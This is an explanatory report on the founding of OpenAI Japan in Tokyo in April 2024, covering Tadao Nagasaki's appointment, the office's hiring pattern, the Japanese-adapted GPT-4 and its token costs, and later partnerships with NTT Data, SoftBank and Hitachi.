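# OpenAI Japan: the opening of the Tokyo office in April 2024 under Tadao Nagasaki

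## Choosing Tokyo and forming the company

OpenAI Japan is the Japanese arm of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office, its first in Asia, on 15 April 2024. It named Tadao Nagasaki, until then the head of Amazon Web Services in Japan, president of OpenAI Japan.

By early 2024 OpenAI was selling to both consumers and companies. Most people knew it for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and gained 100 million monthly users within two months (阿部 2026, *OpenAI が辿るビジネスの変遷*, Daiwa Institute of Research). Large organisations could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023 with stronger privacy promises. More than 600,000 people had signed up for it by the time the Tokyo office opened, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by OODA Loop. Software companies could pay for the API, which lets their own programs send text to OpenAI's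 models and receive an answer. OpenAI did not need an office in Japan to sell any of these products. Daikin, Rakuten and Toyota Connected were all using ChatGPT Enterprise before the office opened, so making the product available is not enough to justify the office.

### The year before the opening

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023, on his first trip abroad since the launch of ChatGPT. He told reporters afterwards that he was considering an office in Japan and wanted to make the models better for the country's language and culture, according to *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), a Reuters story in Arab News Japan. He praised how quickly people in Japan had adopted the technology, and the Taipei Times quoted his parting line: "We'll be back soon." In his reported remarks, he gave no date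 or size for an office.

The government was interested but cautious. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary and top government spokesman, said Japan would consider ChatGPT for official use if OpenAI and others could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Italy had just temporarily banned the chatbot on privacy grounds. *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida*, an earlier version of the Reuters story carried by Aaj English TV, shows that Matsuno spoke shortly before Altman met Kishida, so the government had set this condition before the talks. Matsuno wanted to reduce civil servants' workload. Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, had been more doubtful a few days earlier. He hoped AI would help reform working habits in government, but thought it would be difficult to bring ChatGPT into public offices soon, partly because it produces falsehoods.

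According to Matsuno, Kishida and Altman also discussed copyright infringement, but neither Reuters nor the Taipei Times quoted Altman on the subject. On privacy, he promised to work with Japan to protect users' data, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023).

One meeting is limited evidence, since Altman's tour that spring covered 17 cities, including Singapore, Seoul, New Delhi and Jakarta. But he visited Tokyo before any of those, and he was back by 12 June 2023, when he told students at Keio University that he had become "quite optimistic" about countries coordinating on AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023). Privacy remained an issue, and Japan's privacy commission issued a warning to OpenAI in the middle of that year, according to *OpenAI opens office in Japan amid heightened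 scrutiny from EU regulators*, an article from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek.

Bloomberg first reported the planned Tokyo office in late March 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI finally launched its Japanese office*. The business daily Nikkei gave more detail on 1 April, relayed in English by The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Opens First Asian Hub in Tokyo, Japan*. Nikkei reported that OpenAI would open the office that month, hire locally, and use it to support customers and provide its own services to companies. OpenAI would also join the Japanese government's discussions on AI rules, including on misinformation. Nikkei described these plans as the result of talks that Altman and Kishida had begun a year earlier.

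### Why Tokyo

In its one-sentence official explanation, OpenAI (2024) said it chose Tokyo for its technological leadership, its "culture of service" and a community open to innovation. A company could say much the same about almost any large city, including Seoul or Singapore. The claim about technology also seems at odds with how others see Japan. In *OpenAI bids for Japan business as it opens Tokyo office*, Nussey wrote for Reuters that the country is seen as a laggard in AI, although the telecoms companies SoftBank and NTT were investing in their own language models. Both can be true, and a rich country that is late to a technology may be a better market for it than an early adopter.

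Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a more concrete reason, which was demand. He said at the opening that more than two million people in Japan used OpenAI's services every week, according to Dentsu-ho's *OpenAI Opens First Asian Office in Tokyo* (2024). He also spoke of a backlog of demand, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Opens Tokyo Office, Marking Its Entry Into Asian Market* (2024), which cited Reuters. Demand is the best-documented of the reasons, with a number and named customers behind it, but it explains opening an Asian office in 2024 better than it explains choosing Tokyo. The number is OpenAI's own, and Lightcap gave no comparable figure for Korea, India or anywhere else in Asia. When he told Bloomberg earlier that month about the "pull" OpenAI felt, he meant "places like Japan and Asia broadly", as quoted in Dawn's *OpenAI comes to Asia with new office in Tokyo*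 (2024). He did not put a value on the demand, saying only that he expected a "meaningful contribution from Japan over time".

Lightcap's other reason was policy, where Japan did stand out. He pointed to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper and to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on common rules for advanced AI. Japan held the rotating chair of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2023. Kono had wanted the group's digital ministers to produce a "united message" on AI when they met in Japan that April, and the G7 leaders began the Hiroshima process at their summit in May. By the end of the year they had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most capable systems.

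Those rules would cover OpenAI's products, which gave the company a reason to be in Tokyo specifically. Its behavior fits this explanation. Altman visited the prime minister a year before OpenAI announced the office, and at the ruling party's headquarters the same day he said he hoped Japan would play a part in rule-making. When OpenAI (2025) announced its work with Japan's Digital Agency, it still included international AI governance among its aims. However, the explanation is weakened by the fact that Japan's G7 presidency ended in December 2023, so the period of its greatest influence had passed by the time the office opened.

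Outside observers mostly talked about money, China and talent. Nussey described the opening as part of a worldwide search for new revenue, noting that Altman and Lightcap had hosted hundreds of Fortune 500 executives in the United States and Britain that same month to pitch for business. That explanation seems right, and nothing OpenAI said contradicts it.

 Put more plainly, the Tokyo office was one part of a sales drive that OpenAI was running on three continents at once.

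Nussey wrote that Japan hopes to use AI to compete with an increasingly assertive China, which is a reason for Japan to welcome OpenAI. Experts in Dawn's report, which draws on the news agency AFP, gave a reason for OpenAI to come, saying that geopolitical tension had made Japan more attractive to technology firms than China. That doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Tokyo over cities outside China. The role of talent is harder to assess. Hideaki Yokota of the MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, told AFP that a base in the city should help OpenAI attract young people. But OpenAI listed the new team's functions as government relations, sales, communications, operations and "other functions", without mentioning research or engineering, where competition for talent is fiercest.

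Other American companies were investing more in Japan in the same months. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, had announced plans to spend $2.9 billion over two years on cloud and AI infrastructure and to train three million Japanese workers in AI skills. Amazon Web Services was spending $14 billion on its Japanese cloud, and Google had opened a regional cybersecurity hub. These investments show that OpenAI's view of the market was common. But Microsoft and Amazon were building computing capacity, while OpenAI was opening an office and gave no investment figure in its announcement.

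### The opening on 14 and 15 April 2024

OpenAI's announcement is dated 14 April, and the press conference took place in Tokyo on Monday 15 April. The dates differ because Tokyo is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco at that time of year. Lightcap and Nagasaki spoke on stage. Makoto Ito, managing director of Toyota Connected, joined them as a customer and talked about AI in transport. Altman appeared only in a video message. Dentsu-ho reported that he called the office a first step and said he hoped for a "long-term partnership" with Japan's people, government, businesses and research institutions.

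That statement names the partners but gives no other details. The written announcement was slightly more specific. OpenAI committed to working with the same partners on safe AI tools for Japan's particular needs, and to exploring how AI might help with rural depopulation and labour shortages. It also gave local businesses early access to a version of GPT-4, then its main language model, that it had adapted to Japanese. It planned a wider release through the API "in the coming months", the only one of these plans with even a rough timeframe.

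### The company behind the office

A Japanese company comes into existence when its founders register it with the Legal Affairs Bureau, and they can do this well before announcing an office. OpenAI's Irish company, for example, dates from 24 March 2023, according to Domdomegg's notes for the Wikimedia Commons chart *OpenAI corporate structure.svg*. OpenAI announced its Dublin office only that September.

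Press coverage of the Tokyo opening blurred the distinction between an office and a subsidiary. OpenAI announced an office, but the machine-translated English version of a Dentsu-ho article mentioned establishing a Japanese subsidiary. Nagasaki had been in his post since March 2024, according to *Tadao Nagasaki*, a speaker profile from GRIC, a Japanese start-up conference. This makes it plausible that the company existed before 15 April but does not prove it, because a parent company can hire a president before it registers the subsidiary.

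A foreign parent usually picks one of two legal forms in Japan. A *kabushiki kaisha* (KK) is a stock company with shareholders and directors, and it must publish its balance sheet every year. A *godo kaisha* (GK) resembles an American LLC. Its owners, legally called members, can lose only what they invested and can run the company themselves without a board. A GK needs only one member and does not have to publish its accounts. Outsiders could therefore count on seeing a yearly balance sheet from OpenAI Japan only if it were a KK.

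It remains unconfirmed which of the two legal forms OpenAI Japan has. GRIC calls it "OpenAI Japan, Ltd.", and according to Domdomegg, OpenAI's guidelines for suppliers' invoices use "OAI JAPAN, LTD". OpenAI (2025) used "OpenAI Japan Ltd." in its list of data processors that took effect on 30 April 2025 and kept that name in the June 2026 version. "Ltd." may suggest a KK, but it is only an English rendering, and it is the Japanese name that includes the legal form.

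The National Tax Agency's public register is the place to confirm OpenAI Japan's legal form. The agency gives every registered company a 13-digit corporate number, and a leaflet by the agency (国税庁) includes GKs among the companies that receive one. The sample notice in the agency's *Notification of Corporate Number* (2024) shows the number with the company's Japanese name, its head office address and the date the agency designated the number. OpenAI Japan's legal form, registered name, address and registration date are all unconfirmed. The GK that appears in searches is a different company, SB OAI Japan GK, the joint venture that SoftBank Group and OpenAI launched on 5 November 2025 (SoftBank Group, 2025).

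OpenAI lists OpenAI, LLC, an American company in the group, as the parent of OpenAI Japan, and says the Japanese company provides technical and operational support for the API and the business versions of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help pages, another American entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, invoices customers in Japan and collects the Japanese consumption tax, because the services count as a cross-border supply. So even a published balance sheet for OpenAI Japan would probably show little about how much Japanese customers spend.

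## Choosing a president and hiring the first staff

Tadao Nagasaki had worked for American technology companies since 1998 and had run the Japanese business of two of them before OpenAI made him president of OpenAI Japan. He comes from Fukuoka Prefecture and earned a mathematics degree at California State University, East Bay, in 1993. After a few years at a manufacturing company, he joined the computer maker Dell. In 2000 he moved to F5 Networks Japan, the local arm of a Seattle company that sells network and security products, and he became its president in 2006. In 2011 he took over the Japanese business of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, and he stayed for twelve and a half years.

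Nagasaki's years at AWS best explain his appointment. According to a speaker profile from the investment firm Geodesic Capital, he developed Japan's cloud market "from scratch" and contributed to nearly 4,000 new jobs and investments worth several trillion yen. Speaker profiles are meant to flatter, and the investment figure probably reflects Amazon's decisions more than his. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, also reported that he spent more than a decade in a similar role at F5, but he led its Japanese company for only about five of his eleven years there. Nobody disputes how long he worked at AWS or that he led the business throughout.

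In their profiles of Nagasaki, Geodesic Capital gives April 2024 as his start date at OpenAI and GRIC gives March. He may have joined in March and taken the title publicly in April, though nothing confirms this. The difference matters mainly for working out when the Japanese company was formed.

### The job and the plan

In the English version of its announcement, OpenAI said Nagasaki would lead "commercial and market engagement efforts" and build a local team. The Japanese version more plainly puts him in charge of sales and business development. The two versions also differ on what the team would do. The English version lists global affairs (OpenAI's name for policy and government relations), go-to-market (sales, customer support, marketing and partnerships), communications and operations. The Japanese version replaces go-to-market with planning for products and services. This is more likely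 a translator's way around an awkward English term than a sign that Tokyo would help shape the products, as OpenAI was advertising no product management jobs in Tokyo in October 2026.

Nagasaki described the plan in general terms at the press conference. According to Dentsu-ho, he wanted to spend time understanding what different industries needed, then work out new uses of the technology with customers over several years. The payments news site PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, quoted him as wanting to "build a track record through repeated dialogue" with Japanese companies. On LinkedIn he wrote "Day one again", a version of Amazon's motto.

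He expected to have 10 to 20 local employees by the end of 2024, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens Tokyo office and debuts custom GPT-4 version for Japan* (2024) also reported. This was the only number in his reported remarks, which included no target for revenue or customers.

### The case for a seller

Given the backlog of demand that Lightcap described, it made sense to hire someone who already knew the buyers. Nagasaki had spent twelve years selling American technology to large Japanese companies and public bodies. He had also built up a local organisation for a foreign parent, as he would need to do at OpenAI Japan.

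Nagasaki had sold a similar kind of product at AWS. Customers of OpenAI's API pay for what they use, as cloud customers do, and a seller has to keep them using more after they sign the contract. OpenAI looked for the same background in less senior hires. In *Sales Manager, Enterprise*, an undated vacancy notice for Tokyo, it asked for at least eight years of leading enterprise sales teams and for experience selling software or computing platforms as a service. The duties included managing "consumption revenue forecasts".

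A backlog is a weaker reason to hire a seller than it first appears, because customers who already want the product may instead need people to help them use it. OpenAI's later recruiting in Tokyo tends to support this.

Nagasaki's published profiles include no work on AI research, AI safety or regulation, and OpenAI named none of these among his responsibilities. SiliconANGLE suggested that OpenAI's promise to work with research institutions might lead to joint work with universities on developing models, but nothing about the appointment indicated this. A country president doesn't need to be a researcher, but someone in the office would have to be able to talk to researchers, and the announced functions did not include that role.

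Nagasaki's gap in policy experience is more surprising, given Japan's role in international AI rules. OpenAI put global affairs first in its English list of functions but chose a president with a commercial background. His task was to lead the push for enterprise clients, according to Bloomberg's account, excerpted by OODA Loop. The appointment is decent evidence that revenue came first, regardless of how much policy mattered in the choice of Tokyo.

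### The first hires

Seiji Sasaki is the only early recruit after Nagasaki whose name and start date are known. He joined the go-to-market leadership in June 2024, according to *Seiji Sasaki*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts. He had been country manager in Japan for Slack, the workplace messaging service, and had then run Slack's Japanese and Korean business at its owner, Salesforce. Before that he headed SuccessFactors, the personnel software of the German company SAP. Like Nagasaki, he was an experienced seller of American and European business software. Others may have joined before him, and one profile is weak evidence for the order of hiring.

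It is also unconfirmed whether the office reached the planned 10 to 20 people by the end of 2024, or how many it has had since. The closest later indicator is the 28 Tokyo jobs OpenAI was advertising in October 2026, more than the entire staff it had planned for the end of 2024. This suggests the office had outgrown the original plan, but the number of vacancies doesn't show how many people worked there.

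### What Tokyo was hiring for in 2026

Those 28 jobs came from a list of 800 on OpenAI's careers page, and they give a fairly clear picture of which functions were growing:

| Function | Open jobs in Tokyo |
|---|---|
| Technical work and training for customers | 11 |
| Sales | 8 |
| Customer support | 4 |
| Marketing and growth | 3 |
| Partnerships | 1 |
| Strategy and operations | 1 |

The sales jobs had become specialised, with separate account directors wanted for financial services, manufacturing, the public sector, start-ups, large enterprises and "digital natives", OpenAI's term for companies that grew up online. The partnerships job was to manage the alliance in Japan with AWS, Nagasaki's former employer. Another notice, OpenAI's *Partner Director, Tokyo*, was for a manager to get more business from partnerships OpenAI had already signed.

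None of the 28 Tokyo jobs involved training models or building OpenAI's own products. Many had "engineer" in the title, including forward deployed engineers, who build systems alongside a customer, and specialists in cybersecurity and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But these people would apply finished models to customers' problems. OpenAI's *Manager, Applied AI Architects* describes a team that finds where AI could be useful to a customer, designs a system and helps get it into regular use. The trainers in OpenAI's *AI Deployment Manager (Builder)* aim to make OpenAI "indispensable to how organizations work".

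There were no Tokyo jobs in research or safety either, and none in policy, legal work or communications. On a fair reading of OpenAI's own definition, 27 of the 28 jobs were in go-to-market, one of the four functions in the 2024 announcement. The other job was in strategy and operations.

Many of the 800 jobs, however, gave only a number of locations, such as "2 locations", so some research or policy posts may have been open to people in Tokyo. The list also covers only vacancies, so it would not show a small policy team that was fully staffed. OpenAI at some point sought a lawyer to follow AI regulation in Japan and the wider Asia-Pacific, according to an undated repost on the job board refresh.cv, but the repost does not establish that the lawyer would work in Tokyo or that anyone was hired.

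### London, Dublin and Tokyo

OpenAI had opened two offices abroad before Tokyo, and it set up each of the three differently.

| | London | Dublin | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 June 2023 | September 2023 | 14 April 2024 |
| Stated functions | Research, engineering, go-to-market | Operations, trust and safety, go-to-market, security engineering, legal work | Global affairs, go-to-market, communications, operations |
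| Local head at the start | None named | None | Tadao Nagasaki, president |
| Early size | 10 people by September 2023 | Nine planned | 10 to 20 planned by the end of 2024 |

London was a place to find researchers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) mentioned extending its "research and development footprint" and the city's talent, but named no customers. Dublin was more of an administrative base for Europe, where OpenAI wanted staff for legal work, security, and trust and safety, which deals with misuse of its products.

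The early numbers for London and Dublin come from Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. Tong reported in the Reuters story *ChatGPT creator OpenAI to open Dublin office* that Dublin began with just three open jobs: a payroll specialist, a business role and a lead for policy and partnerships in Ireland. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that Dublin would not be the European headquarters and would have no executive in charge for the time being. He said OpenAI preferred to establish its culture in a new office before growing it.

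The Tokyo office was planned at much the same size, but its president set it apart. OpenAI hired a senior outsider to run a team that barely existed yet, nearly the opposite of what Kwon had described seven months earlier. The change makes sense because researchers in London could work for managers in San Francisco, whereas a big Japanese company deciding whether to buy would probably want to meet someone with authority in Japan.

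The comparison also makes it harder to attribute the lack of research in Tokyo to a general policy of keeping research in San Francisco. In October 2026, London was still recruiting a researcher to work on training models, along with several software engineers, and Zurich had a research opening too. However, every safety research job with a named city was in San Francisco, so Tokyo was no worse off than London for safety research.

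The first plan for an office can change considerably, however. By July 2026 Dublin had become OpenAI's European headquarters, and the company planned to more than triple its staff there to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). That implies it had fewer than 120 people there before. The new jobs were to strengthen research, which had not been one of Dublin's original functions, as well as engineering and business operations. OpenAI could do the same in Tokyo, but its open jobs in October 2026 gave no sign of it.

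### India, Singapore and Seoul

In Japan, OpenAI chose someone to talk to customers, but it hired its first employee in India to talk to the government. Four days after the Tokyo opening, *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) reported that the company had recruited Pragya Misra to lead public policy and partnerships in India. She had headed public affairs at Truecaller, which makes a caller identification app, and had earlier run WhatsApp's campaign against misinformation at Meta. India was in the middle of a general election, and the next government would shape its AI rules.

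Japan's government was already friendly, so sales may well have been the more urgent need in Tokyo. The two cases therefore don't prove that OpenAI cared more about regulation in India. By October 2026 the Indian vacancies were also commercial, with a business marketing lead in Mumbai and a manager of customer-facing technical staff in Bangalore.

OpenAI's Seoul office is the most similar to Tokyo's. It also has its own general manager, Kim Kyoung-hoon, who said in September 2026 that the number of ChatGPT Enterprise users at Korean companies and institutions had grown about 28-fold in a year (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI: AI agents take on bigger share of work at Korean firms*, Korea Times). The next month, Seoul had eight openings, three for account directors, four for technical work and training with customers, and one for strategy and operations. The mix resembles Tokyo's on a smaller scale, again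 with no research roles.

Singapore has a different role. OpenAI had more than 30 openings there. Many were in sales and support, but others served the whole Asia-Pacific region, including jobs in recruitment, pay, deal operations and advertising. OpenAI also wanted manufacturing and hardware engineers in Singapore, and someone to lead its response to safety incidents. That was the only safety job listed for a specific Asian city, and it was operational work, not research.

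OpenAI's regional policy head, Sanghyun Lee, was also based in Singapore. Lee led public policy and government engagement for Japan, Korea, India, Australia and Southeast Asia, but was leaving after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). Tokyo may still have had its own policy staff, but OpenAI's first office in Asia had not become its regional headquarters.

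## Winning business customers

OpenAI already had two million weekly users in Japan and its first named ChatGPT Enterprise customers there, Daikin, Rakuten and Toyota Connected, before the Tokyo office opened, so the office did not bring them in. They are only a rough baseline for judging what came later, because the two million included private individuals and OpenAI did not say how many of them paid. OpenAI wrote that the three companies used ChatGPT Enterprise to automate business processes, help with data analysis and improve internal reporting.

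What was new at the opening was a product, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had adapted to Japanese.

### The Japanese version of GPT-4

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. OpenAI charges for the API by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. Using the API in a language that needs more tokens to say the same thing therefore costs more and takes longer.

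GPT-4 needed about twice as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, for Japanese as for English. Passaglia (2023), in *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?*, traced this to the way OpenAI builds its list of tokens. Computers store text as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and a typical Japanese character takes three. The list starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program then searches a large sample of text for the two tokens that most often appear side by side, adds the pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list has roughly 100,000 entries. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens while many Japanese characters stay in pieces. In GPT-4's list, "dog" was one token, but its Japanese equivalent, 犬, was three. The Lord's Prayer took 68 tokens in English and 142 in Japanese.

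OpenAI said its Japanese model was better at translating and summarising Japanese, cost less to use and ran up to three times faster than GPT-4 Turbo, the standard version at the time. Its one customer example was Speak, an English-learning app that explains users' mistakes in Japanese. With the new model, those explanations came 2.8 times faster, at a 47% lower token cost. In the Japanese text of the announcement, OpenAI attributes the saving to using fewer tokens. If the price per token stayed the same, a 47% saving would mean 47% fewer tokens, which would cut the Japanese prayer from 142 tokens to about 75, close to the English figure.

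For a company paying $1,000 a month for Japanese text from GPT-4 Turbo, the same saving would reduce the bill to $530, or buy almost 1.9 times as much text for $1,000. Speak seems to have used at least part of its saving to generate more text, since OpenAI said the app could now give each user more feedback. An explanation that used to take 14 seconds would take five. The saving applies only to Japanese work. If that made up 60% of the $1,000, the company would save $282, or 28% of the bill.

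These results come from one customer and were reported by OpenAI, the seller. OpenAI published no test set or accuracy scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not check its claim of better translation and summaries. A year earlier, it had reported that GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a large set of exam questions in English and 79.9% on a machine translation of them into Japanese. A score for the new model on the same questions would have shown whether the gap had narrowed. In the thread *Getting access to GPT-4 Japanese model* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting a result fairly close to OpenAI's sample translation by changing the instructions given to ordinary GPT-4 Turbo.

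The wider release that OpenAI had promised "in the coming months" probably never happened. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to the API, has no entry for a Japanese model between April 2024 and June 2025. Developers on the forum looked for a way to apply and could not find one. In a second thread, *How to get access to GPT Custom model for Japanese?*, the reply to a request for access only cited the April promise. Some Japanese companies may have kept using the model privately, which the changelog would not necessarily show.

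The most likely explanation is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released to all API developers on 13 May 2024, 29 days after the Tokyo announcement. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) shows that the number of tokens needed for a short greeting fell from 37 to 26 in Japanese and from 27 to 24 in English. GPT-4o also cost half as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo. Together, the lower price and lower token count would cut the $1,000 bill to about $350.

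| | GPT-4 Turbo | Japanese GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill for the same Japanese text | $1,000 | $530 | About $350 |
| Speed compared with GPT-4 Turbo | – | Up to 3 times | 2 times |
| Who could use it | Any API developer | Selected businesses in Japan | Any API developer |

The difference between the last two bills is only a rough guide, because the middle one is based on a single app and the last on a single sentence that OpenAI picked. The speeds may also be closer than they look. If "2 times" refers to tokens per second, GPT-4o would produce Japanese text about 2.8 times faster than GPT-4 Turbo, because the text needs fewer tokens. Forum users guessed that the Japanese model was an early relative of GPT-4o. The speeds would be consistent with that guess, but the savings fit it less well, and neither announcement mentions a connection.

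Few customers would have had a reason to wait for the Japanese model after May 2024. Japanese buyers got most of what OpenAI had promised them from GPT-4o, a general model released to developers everywhere, and nothing suggests the Tokyo office contributed to it. GPT-4o still did not make Japanese equal to English. *Japanese is the most expensive language in terms of input tokens* (2025), a small test from June 2025, translated part of an essay and counted the tokens in seven languages, and Japanese still needed the most.

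### NTT Data as reseller and customer

OpenAI Japan planned to have 10 to 20 people in its first year, too few to visit every large company in the country. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with NTT Data, a Japanese IT services group that builds and runs systems for banks, manufacturers and public bodies. NTT Data describes itself as OpenAI's first distributor in Japan. According to Capacity's *OpenAI partners with NTT Data to bring AI agents and ChatGPT Enterprise* (2025), the partnership took effect on 1 May and covered selling ChatGPT Enterprise and jointly developing industry-specific AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

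A reseller like NTT Data already has contracts with customers and knows their systems. But selling through a reseller gives OpenAI less direct contact with buyers and makes the results harder for outsiders to see. No figure has emerged for how many licences NTT Data has sold to other companies.

By July 2026, NTT Data had introduced ChatGPT Enterprise across the company and extended Codex to about 9,000 employees, according to OpenAI's customer story *NTT DATA Group cuts incident analysis to 30 minutes with Codex* (2026). Some of these employees were not engineers and used Codex for tasks such as copying travel costs from card statements into expense forms. Weekly active users rose 1.4-fold after NTT Data published a guide and ran training sessions.

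This is some of the best evidence of actual use by a Japanese customer, but it has gaps. The story's headline figures list 9,000 "active" users, but elsewhere it refers to employees who received Codex, which is a weaker claim. It gives no starting number for the 1.4-fold rise. More than 95% of respondents to an internal survey reported productivity gains, but the story omits the number of respondents. The title refers to one analysis of a system failure, which took five engineers three days before Codex and 30 minutes with it. OpenAI presents this as a 99.3% reduction, which assumes the three days were 72 hours of uninterrupted work. With eight-hour days, the reduction in elapsed time is about 98%, which is still very large, but this is one task and probably a favourable one. NTT Data also sells OpenAI's products, so it has a financial reason to report success.

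### What the growth figures cover

Lightcap was in Tokyo on 9 September 2025 for OpenAI's second annual event for executives of large Japanese firms. In an interview that day with the IT trade weekly 週刊BCN, *OpenAI、国内でのLegalOn Technologiesとの連携について一問一答*, he said that OpenAI's consumer business in Japan had grown fourfold in a year and that Japan had become its second-largest market for enterprise sales, after the United States. He also said that ChatGPT Enterprise had gone from three million users to more than five million within a few months. The five million figure is worldwide.

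Three months later, OpenAI reported more than seven million ChatGPT workplace seats worldwide in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). Japan was the top market outside the United States for corporate API customers, according to the investment site iTiger's summary of OpenAI's findings.

| Figure | Date | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million weekly users | April 2024 | Japan |
| Consumer business up fourfold in a year | September 2025 | Japan |
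| Second-largest enterprise market | September 2025 | Japan |
| Top market outside the US for corporate API customers | December 2025 | Japan |
| More than 5 million ChatGPT Enterprise users | September 2025 | Worldwide |
| More than 7 million ChatGPT workplace seats | December 2025 | Worldwide |

Only the first of the Japanese figures, the two million, is a count. Lightcap didn't say whether the consumer business had grown fourfold in users or in revenue, so multiplying the two million by four would be a mistake. The two rankings come without the underlying numbers, so Japan could be second with a third of American sales or with a twentieth.

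It is also hard to tell how much of the growth the office caused. ChatGPT Enterprise seats grew about ninefold worldwide in the year to late 2025, so Japanese sales would very likely have risen without a Tokyo office. Japan's rank is better evidence, since a general boom does not move one country ahead of others. But Japan could rank high because it is one of the largest economies where OpenAI sells, and OpenAI has not said where it ranked before April 2024. Still, a local sales team probably helped with the largest accounts.

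MIXI, the company behind the mobile game Monster Strike, introduced ChatGPT Enterprise throughout the organisation in 45 days, according to OpenAI's *MIXI reimagines communication with ChatGPT* (2025). LegalOn Technologies, which makes software for legal work, formed an alliance with OpenAI in July 2025. Its chief executive, Nozomu Tsunoda, told 週刊BCN that all of the group's roughly 700 staff used ChatGPT. Like NTT Data, LegalOn also helps OpenAI reach other buyers. It is developing agents for its own customers, most of them small and medium-sized companies.

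### SB OAI Japan and the division of work

OpenAI's largest alliance in Japan is SB OAI Japan, a joint venture with SoftBank. SoftBank (2025) announced the plan in February 2025, and the venture launched nine months later. OpenAI owns half, and a holding company owns the other half. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms business, controls the holding company with a 51% stake, and its parent, SoftBank Group, owns the remaining 49%. Under the February plan, SoftBank Corp. would include the joint venture and its revenue in its own accounts.

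SB OAI Japan's only product is Crystal intelligence, a package that combines OpenAI's products with the work of connecting them to a company's data and existing systems. Corporate AI projects often stall during that work. A firm can give every employee a chatbot in a few weeks, but an agent that handles orders across several departments needs access to their databases, rules about what it may do, and someone to fix it when it fails. Under the February plan, OpenAI would supply research, technology and engineering support, and SoftBank Corp. would lend the venture salespeople and engineers.

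OpenAI Japan, by contrast, sells and supports OpenAI's own products, either directly or through resellers such as NTT Data. Still, both companies seek large Japanese customers and use forward deployed engineers. A big manufacturer could buy ChatGPT Enterprise from OpenAI or NTT Data, or get OpenAI's enterprise products as part of Crystal intelligence. SoftBank Group said the venture would market the package "exclusively in Japan", which limits where the venture sells but does not appear to stop OpenAI from selling in Japan by other routes, as the deals with NTT Data and Hitachi show.

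SoftBank appears to deal mainly with OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, while Nagasaki's office appears to handle other large Japanese accounts. Altman spoke for OpenAI when SB OAI Japan launched, and Colin Jarvis, OpenAI's global head of forward deployed engineering, did so in the venture's next major announcement. Nagasaki spoke for OpenAI in both of its announcements with Hitachi. However, quotations in press releases are weak evidence of how either company works day to day.

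SoftBank, one of the joint venture's owners, was also its first customer. It planned to spend $3 billion on introducing Crystal intelligence across its own operations, according to TelecomTV's *SoftBank advances B2B AI with Gen-AX, OpenAI*. The group had also made about 2.5 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, but that figure doesn't show how many its staff still use. In February 2026 SoftBank Corp. was still testing Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for managing agents, inside the company and aimed to bring Crystal intelligence to other firms within the year, according to SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026). No purchase of Crystal intelligence by a company outside the SoftBank Group has been confirmed.

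By June the alliance had also moved into security. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank Group's chief executive, announced a "patching service" that uses OpenAI's technology to protect companies against cyberattacks (Kageyama, 2026, *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks*, Associated Press). The service plans repairs to vulnerable software but leaves people to install them (de Looper, 2026, *SoftBank's OpenAI patching service targets 3,000 firms*). Son hopes to reach 3,000 operators of airports, power systems and other infrastructure, though none had necessarily signed up. SB OAI Japan is probably involved in the service, since OpenAI's partner profile, *SB OAI Japan GK*, lists finding vulnerabilities and planning countermeasures among its work.

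### The Hitachi agreement

Hitachi, the industrial and IT group, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in October 2025. In Hitachi's (2025) announcement, Nagasaki spoke of creating solutions to "global challenges" but gave no details. The agreement of 17 June 2026 was much more specific.

OpenAI's work with Hitachi focuses on old software. Many Japanese companies depend on systems whose designers have retired, and nobody left fully understands how they work. Engineers from both companies will use Codex to read the source code of these systems, reconstruct what each part is meant to do, and test whether a replacement behaves the same way, starting with financial institutions. Hitachi (2026) says it has about 15,000 critical systems in operation in Japan, so the potential market is large. Hitachi also plans to use OpenAI's cybersecurity models, which OpenAI offers only to approved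 defenders, and will try them on its own systems first.

Almost everything in the announcement is still a plan. Hitachi "aims to develop" the modernisation service and "plans to gain access" to the security models. The announcement gives no contract value, number of users or date for the first finished system. The agreement does show that OpenAI Japan can win a serious commitment of engineers from one of the country's biggest companies, which it could not show in 2024.

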